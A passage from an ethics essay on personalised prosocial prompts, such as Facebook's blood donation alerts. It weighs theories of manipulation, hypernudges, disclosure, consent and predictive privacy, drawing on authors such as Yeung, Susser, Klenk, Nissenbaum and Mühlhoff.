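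The economist Robert Sugden complains more generally that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two interpretations of the standard, and that *Nudge* would have been less persuasive if they had kept to one. Sunstein disputes this. Switching is a danger for prosocial prompts because a platform could justify its first prompts by pointing to people who had said they wanted to help, and later ones by pointing to people who said afterwards that they didn't mind.

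The philosopher Joshua Hobbs doubts that forgetting is the main problem. In *Nudging Charitable Giving* (2017), he argues that many people in rich countries don't give to the global poor because they don't care enough, and that a nudge that gets them to give doesn't correct a mistake in their reasoning. He may be right about poverty, but his argument may be weaker for blood donation, where the recipients are often local and the donor may one day need blood too. But most of Facebook's notifications led to no recorded action, even though they went to people who had signed up. Some of those people forgot or were busy, and others probably never much wanted to give.

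### Benefits to other people

If a prompt doesn't serve the recipient's own goals, its supporters have to defend it by what it does for others. Guala and Mittone (2015) argue in *A Political Justification of Nudging* that this is often the better defence even of nudges that seem to be for the chooser's own good. Guala (2017) summarises the argument with the example of Ann, who can either save for a pension or spend her money on travel. Young Ann prefers to travel, old Ann will wish she had saved, and it isn't obvious whose side a government should take. Guala argues that a society full of old people without savings is unsustainable because younger people will end up paying for them, so the government may nudge Ann to protect everyone else.

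Sunstein accepts that costs to others can justify a nudge, and sometimes even a mandate, but he objects when Guala and Mittone also appeal to the moral obligation that citizens would feel to rescue people like Ann later. He replies that citizens might feel obliged to step in if a woman became a poor poet or joined an unpopular religion, but that this wouldn't entitle them to steer her away from either.

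The argument works well for vaccination, since an unvaccinated person may infect others. It works less well for blood donation. Somebody else has to pay for Ann's lack of savings, but a person who doesn't give blood leaves the patient no worse off than if the non-donor had never existed. To extend the argument to blood donation, its supporters have to claim that we may nudge people to provide benefits as well as to prevent harms.

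Nagatsu (2015), in *Social Nudges*, comes closer to making that claim. He defends nudges toward public goods, where each person does best by leaving the work to others but everyone loses if nobody does it. In an invented example, each of 100 villagers can help maintain a flood barrier. A villager who helps loses 3 units of welfare but gives every villager, including themselves, 0.1 units. Helping is never in a villager's narrow interest, since it leaves them 2.9 units worse off whatever the others do. Yet if a nudge gets all 100 to help, each ends up 7 units better off than if no one had.

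Nagatsu notes that this depends on enough people joining in. In the village, helpers gain only if more than 30 people help. If a nudge prompts 20 people to help, each of them loses 1 while the other 80 gain 2. The village still gains 140 in total, so someone who looked only at the total would approve of the nudge.

This is awkward for targeting, which concentrates prompts on the people most likely to change their behaviour, so those people do the work while others benefit. Nagatsu's partial answer is that many people are conditional cooperators, who are happy to contribute if they expect enough others to do so. His main example is "Don't Mess With Texas", an anti-littering campaign during which visible roadside litter fell by 72% in six years. He suggests that the campaign may have succeeded partly because it made Texans expect other Texans to stop littering. But it ran on television and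 on T-shirts, so each person knew that others had seen it. A private notification doesn't create that expectation unless it includes an accurate figure for how many other people are giving.

Hobbs thinks that the needs of the poor give charities a strong initial reason to nudge, but that much depends on how a nudge works. He finds no serious objection to information and reminders. He is more critical of nudges that use selfish motives, such as a library publishing the names of people who donate books, and of defaults that collect money from people who haven't noticed them. The philosopher Judith Lichtenberg had already defended charity nudges, arguing that relieving suffering matters more than the donor's motives. Hobbs replies that this would be right if we had to choose only once, but that donors have to be asked again next year, and appeals to status do little to make them care about the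 cause.

On this view, a plain notification about a blood shortage is acceptable, and so is sending it on Thursday because a donor is free then. The case is harder if the platform learns that one donor responds to need and another to praise, and words each message accordingly. Ivanković and Kudlek are more willing than Hobbs to allow nudges that work through mental shortcuts, but they ask that such nudges be easy to resist, save people mental effort and not obscure the moral reasons for acting. A message about praise could still obscure those reasons.

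### What the public accepts

Surveys can't settle whether a nudge is ethical, but they give some idea of what people would object to. Hagman and colleagues (2015) described eight nudges to 952 people in Sweden and the United States. Sunstein reports how many found them acceptable, including these five:

| Nudge | Main beneficiary | Sweden | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter saying that paying tax is right | Others | Over 80% | Over 80% |
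| Deterrent pictures on cigarette packets | The person nudged | 81% | 72.6% |
| Healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria | The person nudged | 82.6% | 76.4% |
| Organ donation unless people opt out | Others | Over 60% | 42.9% |
| Carbon fee on flights unless people opt out | Others | Over 60% | 45.7% |

Hagman and colleagues found that people generally preferred pro-self nudges, which benefit the person nudged, to pro-social ones, which benefit society. But the tax letter in the table benefits others and was about as popular as anything on the list, which suggests that who benefits is only part of the explanation. The two nudges that most Americans rejected were both defaults, and Sunstein suspects that people dislike having their inertia used against them, especially when the result is expensive or morally sensitive. A blood donation prompt is more like the letter than the defaults, though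 people may tolerate it less because giving blood, unlike paying tax, is not a legal duty.

The level of support is also uncertain. *Low support for nudging among Swedes in a population-representative sample* reports a later survey whose main result is hard to reconcile with the large Swedish majorities in the table. None of the five nudges uses data about individuals, so approval of a tax letter should not be treated as approval of a platform that predicts who will give in to an appeal. Mills cites work by Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues, who found that people generally like personalisation when it recommends products but are less favourable when it selects political advertisements. Appeals for blood could resemble either, and appeals to vote are probably closer to political advertisements.

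### A forgetful donor and a person who has decided not to give

Dina has given blood twice and means to do so again, but she keeps forgetting. A prompt helps her do what she already wants to do, so it meets the "as judged by themselves" standard even without considering the patient's needs. If the platform has learned that she ignores messages at work and acts on them in the evening, it can use that prediction to send her one useful notification instead of five that she would ignore. Hobbs, Sunstein, and Ivanković and Kudlek could probably all accept prompting her this way.

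Erik fainted the last time he gave blood and has decided not to do it again. A prompt to donate doesn't help him do anything he wants, and he isn't harming anyone by staying at home. If he has a duty to help others, it is an imperfect one, which he can fulfil by giving money or volunteering instead. Asking him once still seems fine, just as it is fine for a stranger with a collecting tin to ask.

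Targeting often works in Erik's favour. His uplift is probably close to zero, so a platform that ranks people by uplift will leave him alone, whereas one with a uniform policy will keep asking him. But suppose the platform learns from its model that people like Erik tend to give in after the third message, if it arrives late at night and mentions a child. His uplift is now positive, and the five steps alone imply that the platform should send all three messages. The formula above would rule this out only if the platform knew how much of a burden donating would be for him, which it doesn't.

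Supporters should therefore add a rule that a refusal stands whatever the model predicts. Patients would lose little, since most people who have firmly decided against giving won't change their minds because of a notification. The rule is hard to apply if Dina and Erik have both ignored their last five prompts, because they then look alike in the data. A model might learn to tell them apart by their other behaviour, but asking them would be simpler and more reliable.

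## The objection that personalised prompts manipulate people

A rule that platforms must respect refusals would spare Erik the late-night message about a child, but it wouldn't explain what is wrong with sending it. Many critics would say the platform is manipulating him, because it has learned when he gives in and asks him then. Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, especially whether it has to be hidden. Their answers affect which prompts a platform may send and whether it can fix the problem by explaining what it is doing.

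### Hypernudges

Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps, both of which steer drivers without forcing them. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, while Google Maps gives new directions whenever a driver takes a different turning or traffic builds up. Yeung calls this adaptive kind of nudge a hypernudge. It adjusts to what each person does and to trends across all users, and it sends data to the designer, who can use it for other purposes. If Erik ignored a morning alert, such a system might send the next one in the evening, then use his response to time alerts to people like him.

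Yeung objects partly to motive, since companies use these systems mainly to make money. A platform that only wanted to help hospitals could answer that objection. It would have more trouble with Yeung's other main objection, that nudges which exploit mental weaknesses bypass people's reasoning and so treat them with contempt, because a good cause doesn't change how the influence works. People also can't check what a system is doing to them if its workings are complex and a trade secret.

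Yeung thinks platforms can't defend these practices by saying that users accepted the terms of service, for several reasons. Most people don't read privacy policies, and Yeung cites an estimate that reading them all would take someone 244 hours a year. A detailed notice would overwhelm people, and a short one would leave out what they need to know. Companies also find new uses for data after people have agreed to share it. Facebook relied on users' acceptance of its terms when it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people to study how emotions spread, but Yeung doubts that even Facebook had such an experiment in mind when those users accepted the terms.

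Yeung adds that the right not to be deceived is separate from the right to privacy, so letting a company use your data doesn't mean you have agreed to let it deceive you. On this view, a donor who signs up for blood alerts has agreed to hear about shortages, but not to receive messages designed around whatever she finds hard to refuse.

Yeung describes hypernudges as "extremely powerful and potent", but when Facebook used a model to choose which hospital to tell donors about, the model had at most a small effect. Still, a weak attempt at manipulation can be wrong, just as a lie can be wrong even if nobody believes it. And small effects on individuals can add up on a platform with so many users.

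Mills (2022), in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge*, defines a hypernudge more precisely as a system of nudges that changes over time and in response to feedback. On this definition, a single notification can't be a hypernudge, however personal it is. Mills also excludes a set of text messages that reminded American students about their financial-aid forms. The texts depended on how far each student had got, but a short script chose them and they changed only at fixed intervals. Facebook's blood donation experiment is a borderline case, because its model took account of donors' recent actions but sent each donor only one notification every 14 days.

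Mills thinks an important difference between hypernudges and ordinary nudges is that hypernudges continue after people ignore them. A driver who takes a speed hump too fast is soon past it, but a driver who misses a turn immediately gets another instruction from the GPS. Avoiding a hypernudge therefore takes repeated effort, and sometimes the only way to stop it is to leave the service. This helps explain why the thirtieth blood alert may be objectionable even if each of the 30 would be fine on its own. Mills also counts it as a burden that these systems have to experiment on their users. Well-meaning platforms impose this burden too if they run experiments to estimate uplift.

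### Whether manipulation has to be hidden

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally exploits weaknesses in someone's decision-making in ways the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily discover. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. A robber with a gun, for example, wants the victim to know why they are handing over their wallet. Nutrition labels are open and help people think, so they aren't manipulative under this definition, but putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is.

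Susser and colleagues think that manipulation always does some harm, even when it makes people better off, because it interferes with how they reach their own decisions. They allow that a benefit can outweigh this harm, for instance if manipulating someone is the only way to save that person's life. This exception doesn't fit blood donation well, because the donor isn't the one in danger, and when more blood is needed, a platform can usually ask more people instead.

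Other theories don't require the influence to be hidden. Susser and colleagues list three from a survey by the philosopher Robert Noggle: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as pressure short of coercion, and as trickery. Noggle defends a version of the trickery theory, in which manipulators try to get people to make some mistake in what they believe, want or feel. By that definition, a message that made someone feel guilty about something that wasn't her fault would be manipulative, even if she could see what the sender was trying to do.

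Susser and colleagues suspect that someone who guilt-trips you openly has usually tried to hide it and failed. They argue that once you notice the influence, you can take it into account like any other. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues instead that manipulation is sometimes overt, so hiddenness can't define it. Klenk's test is whether the sender chose the method in order to show the other person reasons for acting. A manipulator doesn't care whether the method does this and picks whatever works. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk drops the theory's earlier name, "carelessness", because many manipulators plan very carefully.

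To see what difference this makes, suppose that Farah has signed up for blood alerts and the platform is choosing between four prompts:

- a plain alert that a hospital 2 km away is short of blood
- the same alert, sent when the platform predicts that Farah is feeling guilty
- a message naming three of her friends who gave last week
- a message saying that everyone is counting on her, which the platform chose because she tends to yield to social pressure

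The theories seem to give these answers to whether each prompt is manipulative:

| Prompt | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Pressure | Trickery | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain alert | No | No | No | No | Only if the sender chose it just because it works |
| Alert timed to guilt | Yes | Probably | No | If the guilt has another cause | Yes |
| Friends' names | Probably not | Partly | If friends will see her response | If the names give a false impression | Depends on the sender's aim |
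| "Everyone is counting on you" | Yes | Yes | Probably | If it isn't true | Yes |

Only Klenk's theory raises any doubt about the plain alert. Suppose the platform tested 50 versions and kept the plain one because it got the most responses. Because the platform wasn't trying to inform Farah, the alert is manipulative on this theory, even though an identical one from a nurse wouldn't be. That may seem odd, since Farah reads the same words either way, but the theory identifies a real problem with systems trained on responses. If an appeal to guilt had done better in the test, the platform would have sent that.

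The alert timed to guilt also uses the same words, but most of the theories count it as manipulative. Susser and colleagues discuss a psychiatrist who advertises to people with suspected depression at the times of day when they feel worst. They would condemn this as manipulative, and the alert works the same way. It is plausible that a platform could predict such moods. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents about detecting when teenagers felt "defeated" or like a "failure", though Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements at them.

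Under the trickery theory, the answer is less definite because it depends on why Farah feels guilty. If she promised a friend that she would give blood and then didn't, the alert reaches her when she is thinking about a real obligation. If she shouted at her son that morning, giving blood won't make it up to him. The platform is unlikely to know the reason for her guilt. Some personalised timing exploits no weakness, such as sending Dina's alert in the evening, when she is free to act on it.

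Naming friends is harder to classify. Susser and colleagues include it among the things a manipulator might do, since people tend to copy others, but Farah can easily work out why the names are there. She also learns something useful from them, such as that people she knows found donating manageable. The message becomes pressure if her friends will find out whether she gave, and a kind of trick if the platform names three donors and leaves out 300 friends who didn't give, giving her the wrong idea of what is normal.

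The theories largely agree about telling Farah that everyone is counting on her, but they disagree again if the platform adds that it chose these words because she tends to yield to social pressure. The influence is no longer hidden, so for Susser and colleagues it may no longer be manipulation. For Klenk it still is, because the platform still chose the words for their effect. Klenk's answer seems better here. A friend who says "I'm going to make you feel guilty now" and then does it is still guilt-tripping you. Hiding an influence makes it harder to resist, but doesn't seem essential to manipulation.

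### Moral judgement and moral worth

A prompt that tricks no one might still leave the recipient with less of a moral decision to make. Isabel Richards raised this worry in a 2025 article, *Hypernudging: A Threat to Moral Autonomy?* *Hypernudging and Predictive Design* (Simion, 2025) cites that article and develops a similar argument. For Simion, moral autonomy requires reflective distance, the ability to question an impulse and weigh reasons before acting. Systems that respond instantly and remove every obstacle leave people less time to do this.

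The argument is mostly theoretical, and its strength probably depends on what the prompt asks people to do. Someone can give money with one tap, seconds after reading a message. Farah would have to book an appointment, travel to the hospital and answer questions about her health, which leaves her plenty of time to change her mind.

*How Nudging Upsets Autonomy* (Enoch, 2024) argues that even the best nudges conflict with autonomy. Enoch separates ruling yourself from acting in line with your deepest commitments, and thinks full autonomy requires the right connection between them. If a nudge gets someone to do what she is committed to doing, her actions match her commitments partly because of the nudge and not because she governed herself. According to the summary on PhilPeople, Van Oosterum's reply, *On Autonomy, Nudges, and Scaffolding* (2025), accepts that nudges can break this connection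 but argues that some break it only for a while and strengthen it in the long run.

Reminders might, for example, get Dina into the habit of giving blood, after which she wouldn't need them. A platform that ranks people by response probability would keep sending them because she would be likely to respond, whereas one that ranks people by uplift would tend to stop because she would have become more likely to donate without a reminder.

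Whether a prompted donation deserves moral credit is a further question. Kant held that an action has moral worth only if the person does it from duty. More recently, the philosopher Julia Markovits has argued that it has moral worth if the person's reasons for doing it are the reasons that make it right. If people ought to give blood, it is because patients need it. So if an alert reminds Dina of this and she gives for the patients' sake, on her view the alert does not reduce the moral worth of Dina's donation. If Erik gives only to stop the messages, he does a good thing for a reason unrelated to why it is good. John Stuart Mill, however, thought that the motive has nothing to do with whether an action is right.

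Many donors have mixed motives. Farah might give partly because patients need blood and partly because she saw her friends' names. She can still deserve credit, especially if the patients' need alone would have moved her to give.

Defenders of prompts can answer both worries by saying that a prompt gives people a reason or an occasion to help and leaves the judgement to them. Levy (2017), in *Nudges to reason*, defends nudges that make people more receptive to evidence, and argues that they threaten autonomy at most when used in certain ways. A prompt can also ask for a moral judgement directly. In the experiments in *Increasing altruistic and cooperative behaviour with simple moral nudges* (2017), people who first said what they thought was the morally right thing to do were more generous and cooperative in games involving money, and the effect lasted into a second interaction. In the 2019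 version of the research, such questions also raised donations to real charities by 39% to 47%. A platform may therefore be able to get a large effect without exploiting anyone's weaknesses.

This answer works well for the plain alert but badly for the alert timed for when Farah feels guilty and the message that everyone is counting on her. Both are effective partly because they make it harder for her to weigh the reasons.

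*Are Health Nudges (Dis)Empowering?* divides people into those who already want what a nudge promotes, those who oppose it and those with no clear preference. The article argues that a nudge mainly puts the autonomy of the undecided at risk, since the willing only need reminding and the opposed will resist. That seems reasonable for one message that is easy to ignore. But a hypernudge keeps adjusting its messages, and may eventually produce one that Erik doesn't resist. The article also notes a worry, which some authors call infantilisation, about people who receive nudges for years.

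### Whether disclosure solves the problem

If the main problem were that the influence is hidden, platforms could solve it by disclosing the influence. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that the manager has made healthy food more prominent to help customers choose it. She accepts that the sign may stop the nudge from being manipulative, but expects the nudge to work less well, and quotes Bovens's remark that such techniques "work best in the dark".

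Experiments have mostly not supported this expectation. In *Can nudges be transparent and yet effective?*, Bruns and colleagues (2018) asked people to contribute to climate protection, with a contribution set as the default. They told some participants that the default might influence them, told others its purpose, and told a third group both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures significantly changed its effect. Gråd and colleagues (2021) found that every group that received a nudge gave more to charity than the group that didn't. Asking people to consider what was right still increased donations when the researchers disclosed why they were asking, and participants who considered the nudges manipulative did not give less.

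In three experiments, Michaelsen and colleagues (2021) compared ways of presenting a prosocial choice, including a preselected donation of 20 cents. More people made the prosocial choice when it was the default, but they didn't report feeling less autonomous, even when the researchers disclosed the nudge. Mills cites five studies in which disclosed nudges still worked, and *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* describes disclosed nudges as no less effective than hidden ones.

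The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that disclosure has no effect. In an experiment with 50 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference between any two groups is about 0.4 standard deviations. If a default raised average donations by 0.4 standard deviations and disclosure cut that effect in half, the experiment would usually find no significant difference between the disclosed and undisclosed defaults.

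It is also unclear whether we should want nudges to work just as well when they are disclosed. This would be reassuring if it meant that they never depended on secrecy, but not if it meant that knowing about an influence doesn't help people resist it. Susser and colleagues argue that a bare notice isn't enough, because people also need to understand who is influencing them, how and why. *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* raises another problem that disclosure doesn't solve, because nudges often work through things that people don't regard as reasons. For example, the position of a button is no reason to give blood, even if a label explains why the button is there.

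People seem to distinguish between kinds of nudges. In the three studies in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, participants expected a default to make them feel less autonomous, but didn't expect this of a message about what other people do. This offers some support for telling Farah about friends who gave. But the participants only imagined the nudges, and nobody had chosen a message to suit their particular weaknesses.

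Calboli, in *Personalized transparency in digital nudging*, suggests that governments could tailor the disclosure to each person, such as by using text for some people and pictures for others. Calboli also considers leaving out the disclosure for people who already tend to think carefully, to avoid distracting them, but rejects this if it would make them less likely to think about the nudge. This condition is sensible but hard to check, because a choice doesn't show how someone made it. As Calboli notes, a customer who picks French fries over salad may have thought carefully or not at all. Personalised disclosure would also require a platform to profile how people think, even though the disclosure is meant to protect them from the effects of profiling.

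Most of these experiments tested nudges that were the same for everyone. A platform with a targeting rule would instead have to disclose that it had predicted how each person would react. In 2022 Mills knew of no study of whether hypernudges still work when people know about them, and in 2023 Calboli wrote that the effect of personalised disclosure was unknown.

*Why Am I Seeing This Ad?* (Kim, Barasz and John, 2019) found that advertisements worked less well when advertisers disclosed that they had inferred information about people than when they disclosed using information people had given them. Carrella and colleagues (2025) found that advertisements matched to people's personalities kept an advantage even when people were warned about the matching. If blood alerts resemble the advertisements in the 2019 study, disclosing that they rely on predictions about people would reduce donations.

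No one seems to have published a test of this with prosocial prompts, but a platform could easily run one. In its 2019 experiment, Facebook could have taken half of the notifications for which its model chose the hospital and added a line saying that it had used a prediction. Each half would have contained about 206,000 notifications to donors with a choice of hospitals, enough to detect a fall in the action rate from 3.9% to 3.7%.

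## The view that only consent makes such targeting acceptable

Some people think a platform needs people's agreement before it targets them. Telling donors that it used a prediction to choose their hospital isn't enough, because that doesn't ask whether they agree. The usual way to get agreement is opt-in, where the platform sends nothing until a person asks. If Farah asks to hear about blood shortages, an alert gives her what she wanted, so it is hard to call it an intrusion. But by signing up, she may not have agreed to everything the platform does to choose which alerts she gets.

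### What a sign-up covers

A system like Facebook's involves four things that a donor might or might not permit:

| Permission | Example | Does Farah's sign-up cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| To alert her | Telling her that a nearby hospital is short of blood | Yes |
| To make predictions from her past behaviour | Sending alerts in the evening because she ignores them at work | Partly |
| To infer sensitive traits | Pausing her alerts because she seems to be pregnant | No |
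| To include her in experiments | Withholding an alert at random to measure uplift | Probably not |

Even the permission to send alerts has limits. Farah asked for alerts about giving blood, so the platform shouldn't start sending her appeals for money. If she signed up in 2019 and has ignored every alert since, it should also check whether she still wants them.

Farah would probably expect a blood service to use the date of her last donation, but not the number of Facebook friends she has. Signing up plausibly counts as consent to the use of data that a donor would expect the service to use, but a platform that wants to use more should ask.

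A platform can infer sensitive traits without meaning to. Blood services ask donors about illness, pregnancy and sexual history, and turn some people away because of their answers. A model that learns who responds to blood alerts may therefore give low scores to people with those traits, even if nobody designed it to detect them. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum makes the general point in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) that machine learning can sort people for different treatment without using any named category.

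The case for targeting by uplift depends on permission to experiment, which most people don't clearly give when they sign up. A platform could ask for it when people join, by telling them that it sometimes holds back alerts to find out whether they help.

### What a prediction can reveal

A prompt can be welcome and still expose something private. Suppose everyone in Farah's office gets an alert about Friday's blood drive except her. Her colleagues may guess that she is ill or pregnant. Where donation rules exclude men who have sex with men, a missing alert could hint at a man's sexuality. If an appeal goes only to people the platform considers rich, anyone who sees it on Farah's phone learns something about her finances. If a hospice asks her for money a week after her mother dies, she may be glad to give but wonder how the platform knew about the death.

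Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity helps explain what is wrong in these cases. It treats privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared. If Farah tells a nurse at the blood bank in confidence that she is pregnant, the flow is appropriate, but it would be inappropriate for the nurse to sell the same information to a marketing company.

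Contextual integrity doesn't support the view that only consent matters, because it treats consent as one of several conditions on which information can pass, including confidentiality and legal requirement. A blood bank doesn't need special permission to check when Farah last gave, because the check protects donors and is part of what blood banks are for. Nissenbaum allows that health services may sometimes pass on patients' information against their wishes to stop a disease from spreading. Even if Farah clicked "I agree", it wouldn't be appropriate for a blood service to sell her medical history.

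Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold data doesn't automatically cover whatever a company can infer from it. Shoppers may accept that a store knows what they bought but still be shocked that it has worked out they are pregnant. If people expect Facebook to learn their sexual orientation only when they post it, Facebook breaks that expectation by inferring it from their list of friends, even if it obtained the list legitimately.

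The theory is less helpful when a platform uses the same information in a new way. Facebook might know when Farah last gave blood and use the date either to avoid asking her again too soon or to choose a message that makes her feel guilty. Farah, Facebook and the date are the same in both cases. Nissenbaum is increasingly persuaded that the theory should also specify how the recipient uses the information, as the computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged. Prosocial targeting seems a good reason to add that requirement.

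The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff focuses on the predictions themselves. In *Predictive privacy* (2021), he argues that a system violates a person's predictive privacy if, without that person's knowledge or against their will, it predicts sensitive information about them from data on many other people, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect somebody's well-being or freedom. His later article with the same main title (2023) sets a lower bar, since it is enough that the prediction could lead to unequal treatment.

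Neither definition requires the prediction to be correct or a human to see it. Mühlhoff uses the term "prediction gap" for the step from a statistic about a population to an uncertain prediction about one person. In a hypothetical example, 200 of 10,000 women who have signed up for alerts are pregnant. A model flags 80% of those 200, but also 5% of the other 9,800. Of the 650 women it flags, 490, or about three-quarters, aren't pregnant. If the platform only pauses their blood alerts, the harm to each of them is slight. The harm would be much worse if the platform also used the flag to show baby products to a woman who had just miscarried.

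Mühlhoff also explains why individual consent does not fully protect people. Some Facebook users state their sexual orientation on their profiles. A platform can train a model to link those statements to what the same users "like", then use it to predict the orientation of everyone else, including people who deliberately left the question blank. Because Facebook has more than two billion users, even a small percentage who answer would provide millions of examples. The same method works for health, and Mühlhoff cites researchers who predicted depression and diabetes from Facebook posts.

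So a platform can still make predictions about Farah if she keeps her own information private, and if she shares it, she helps the platform make predictions about other people. Mühlhoff concludes that data protection needs rights that groups can exercise together. But an opt-in rule would still help if it covered using a model as well as collecting the data. If Facebook ran its donor model only on people who had agreed to it, it wouldn't make those predictions about anyone else.

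### Two cases without consent

The news feed experiment that Yeung criticised appeared in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014), by Kramer, Guillory and Hancock. For one week in January 2012, they changed the news feeds of 689,003 people. Software hid some friends' posts containing positive words from one group, and some containing negative words from another. For two comparison groups, it hid a similar share of posts at random.

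The effects on emotion were tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per 1,000 words, and about 0.4 more negative ones. People who saw fewer negative posts wrote about 0.7 fewer negative words per 1,000. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% less overall, a larger effect that got less attention.

Kramer and his co-authors relied on users' acceptance of Facebook's terms, and also pointed out that software had counted the words in posts, so no researcher read them. This may answer a complaint about how Facebook used people's data, but it doesn't show that users had agreed to an experiment on their emotions. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. But Verma still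 considered it "a matter of concern" that Facebook might not have fully respected informed consent and the chance to opt out.

Researchers still disagree about the study. *Research Ethical Norms, Guidance and the Internet* cites one scholar who considers it acceptable and wants more research of this kind, and another who opposes it. On consent specifically, Straub and Burton (2025) write in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics of social media experiments* that university ethics committees are right not to treat acceptance of a platform's terms as informed consent to an experiment.

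Facebook's suicide-risk detection is very different because it is meant to help the person it makes predictions about. According to New Atlas, Facebook began testing it in 2017 and had introduced it in many countries by late 2018, though not in Europe. The system is still running. According to Meta's *Suicide prevention*, it uses machine learning to find posts with worrying phrases and comments, and employees review those posts and contact emergency services if someone seems to be in immediate danger.

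Meta (2026) reports that it made more than 19,000 such referrals in the previous year and is building the ability to make them from conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. In four countries it also alerts parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager's chats with Meta AI suggest a risk of suicide or self-harm. A person reviews each chat first, and Meta alerts the parent even when the teenager's intent is ambiguous.

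The psychiatrist John Torous and the biostatistician Ian Barnett argued in 2019 that the detection system should meet the standards of clinical research, including outside review and informed consent, CBS News reported. The legal scholar Mason Marks proposed that suicide prediction be opt-in only and that users have a clear way to leave and delete their data. His article *Artificial Intelligence-Based Suicide Prevention* (2019) warns of unnecessary confinement, violent confrontations with police and a higher risk of suicide. Toomey, in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don't Let the Perfect be the Enemy of the Good*, called regulating the system like medicine "misguided and alarmist".

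The 19,000 referrals don't settle this dispute, because the number doesn't show how many of those people were in danger or what happened when the police arrived. But the case does count against the view that only consent can justify a prediction. Someone may die within hours and be unable to answer a consent form, and an opt-in system would miss people at risk who had never thought to join. Prediction without opt-in is easier to defend in such an emergency, provided that the response benefits the person at risk.

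Neither this defence nor the defence of manipulating someone to save that person's life extends to blood donors, because donors aren't the ones in danger. A platform can also ask donors for permission long before it needs to send an alert.

A good purpose doesn't make every use of a prediction acceptable either. In 2014 the British charity Samaritans launched an app that scanned tweets for signs of suicidal thoughts and alerted other Twitter users. *Social Media Suicide Watch* reports that the app met an immediate backlash, partly because bullies and stalkers could have used the alerts to find vulnerable people. In Nissenbaum's terms, the app sent the information to the wrong recipients. The article proposes instead that users choose whether to share such data with mental health professionals.

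Surveys suggest that many people also judge the use of their data by its purpose and recipient. One example is the contrast that Kozyreva and colleagues found between product recommendations and political advertisements. Nissenbaum reports that in two large studies with Kirsten Martin, people considered all five parts of an information flow when judging privacy. *Who Tweets?* cites an online pilot survey of 255 people, in which 82% were at most slightly concerned about university researchers using their social media information.

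That last figure comes from a small survey and is about researchers using existing posts. It doesn't show that people would accept being experimented on, and *Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Research Using Social Media*, a review of such surveys, notes how angry users were about the emotional contagion study. People might be more willing to let a platform predict when to ask them to donate blood than when to show them an advertisement, but these surveys didn't test that.

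### Whether opt-in works in practice

The most familiar objection is Yeung's, that people rarely read terms of service and that no notice can be both short and complete. Nissenbaum (2011) calls the second problem the "transparency paradox" in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*.

Patients don't fully understand consent forms for surgery either. Nissenbaum thinks those forms work because patients trust the system behind them, including doctors' training, professional codes and oversight by other doctors. Online, people have only the consent form to rely on. This suggests that a sign-up run by a blood service, which has its own duties to donors, may deserve more trust than an identical one run by a platform.

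The paradox is less serious for simple requests. "May we use your past responses to decide when to alert you?" fits on a phone screen, and most people could answer it sensibly. Asking permission to infer sensitive traits is much harder, because the platform may not know which traits its model is inferring. If the platform can't tell Farah what it is inferring, she can't give informed consent. In that case, it should leave out data likely to reveal such traits and test whether the model's scores still correlate with them.

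A second problem is that opt-in reaches fewer people. Most people keep whatever setting they start with, as Luger-Bazinger and colleagues note, so many willing helpers will never look for a sign-up page. Facebook's blood donation tool had 100 million sign-ups, but that was at most about 5% of Facebook's users worldwide, although the tool wasn't available everywhere.

In a hypothetical example, 100,000 of a platform's million eligible users sign up for blood donation alerts. An alert raises their chance of giving blood by 4 percentage points, but everyone else's by only 0.5 points.

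| Group | People alerted | Extra donations | Alerts per extra donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed up | 100,000 | 4,000 | 25 |
| Not signed up | 900,000 | 4,500 | 200 |

Restricting alerts to people who signed up would avoid 90% of the interruptions but lose more than half of the possible extra donations. A supporter of targeting would want to find the willing helpers among the other 900,000, but the platform would have to profile all of them to do so, including those who would most object to being profiled.

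A reasonable compromise is to invite everyone once, in the same words, and then target only the people who accept. The invitation is an unrequested prompt, so it breaks the strictest form of opt-in, but without it few people would know they could opt in. Because the invitation goes to everyone, sending it requires no predictions about individual users. The platform would still miss people who ignore the invitation but would have responded to a real shortage. In an emergency, it could reach some of them by sending everyone nearby the same appeal.

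For experiments, Straub and Burton suggest that researchers design consent notices with users, try interventions on small groups first and agree in advance on when to stop. They also propose juries of randomly selected users to review planned studies. A jury can't consent on Farah's behalf, but it might notice problems that she would miss. Even well-intentioned studies can cause harm. In one that Straub and Burton cite, researchers replied to 2,000 Twitter users to correct false political news, and the users went on to share more partisan and toxic content.

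### Letting people choose their own prompts

A platform could avoid some predictions by asking people what they want. Farah might choose to receive requests for blood but not money, at most once a month, in plain alerts without her friends' names. Her choices would give the platform a reason to treat her differently from other donors, and it would not have to guess her preferences. Asking might also work better than predicting, if people know what motivates them.

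Lipman, Alvarez Colic and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Tailoring through choice*, with 839 students at Dutch universities. Each student chose between a healthier and a less healthy snack, such as a mandarin or a small chocolate bar. The researchers encouraged the healthier choice with a payment of €0.10, calorie information, or a message that 60% of people chose healthily. They randomly assigned about half the students to get one of these or nothing, and let the other half pick one of the three. Of those who could pick, 51% took the payment, 41% the calorie information and 8% the message.

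| Group | Chose the healthier snack |
|---|---|
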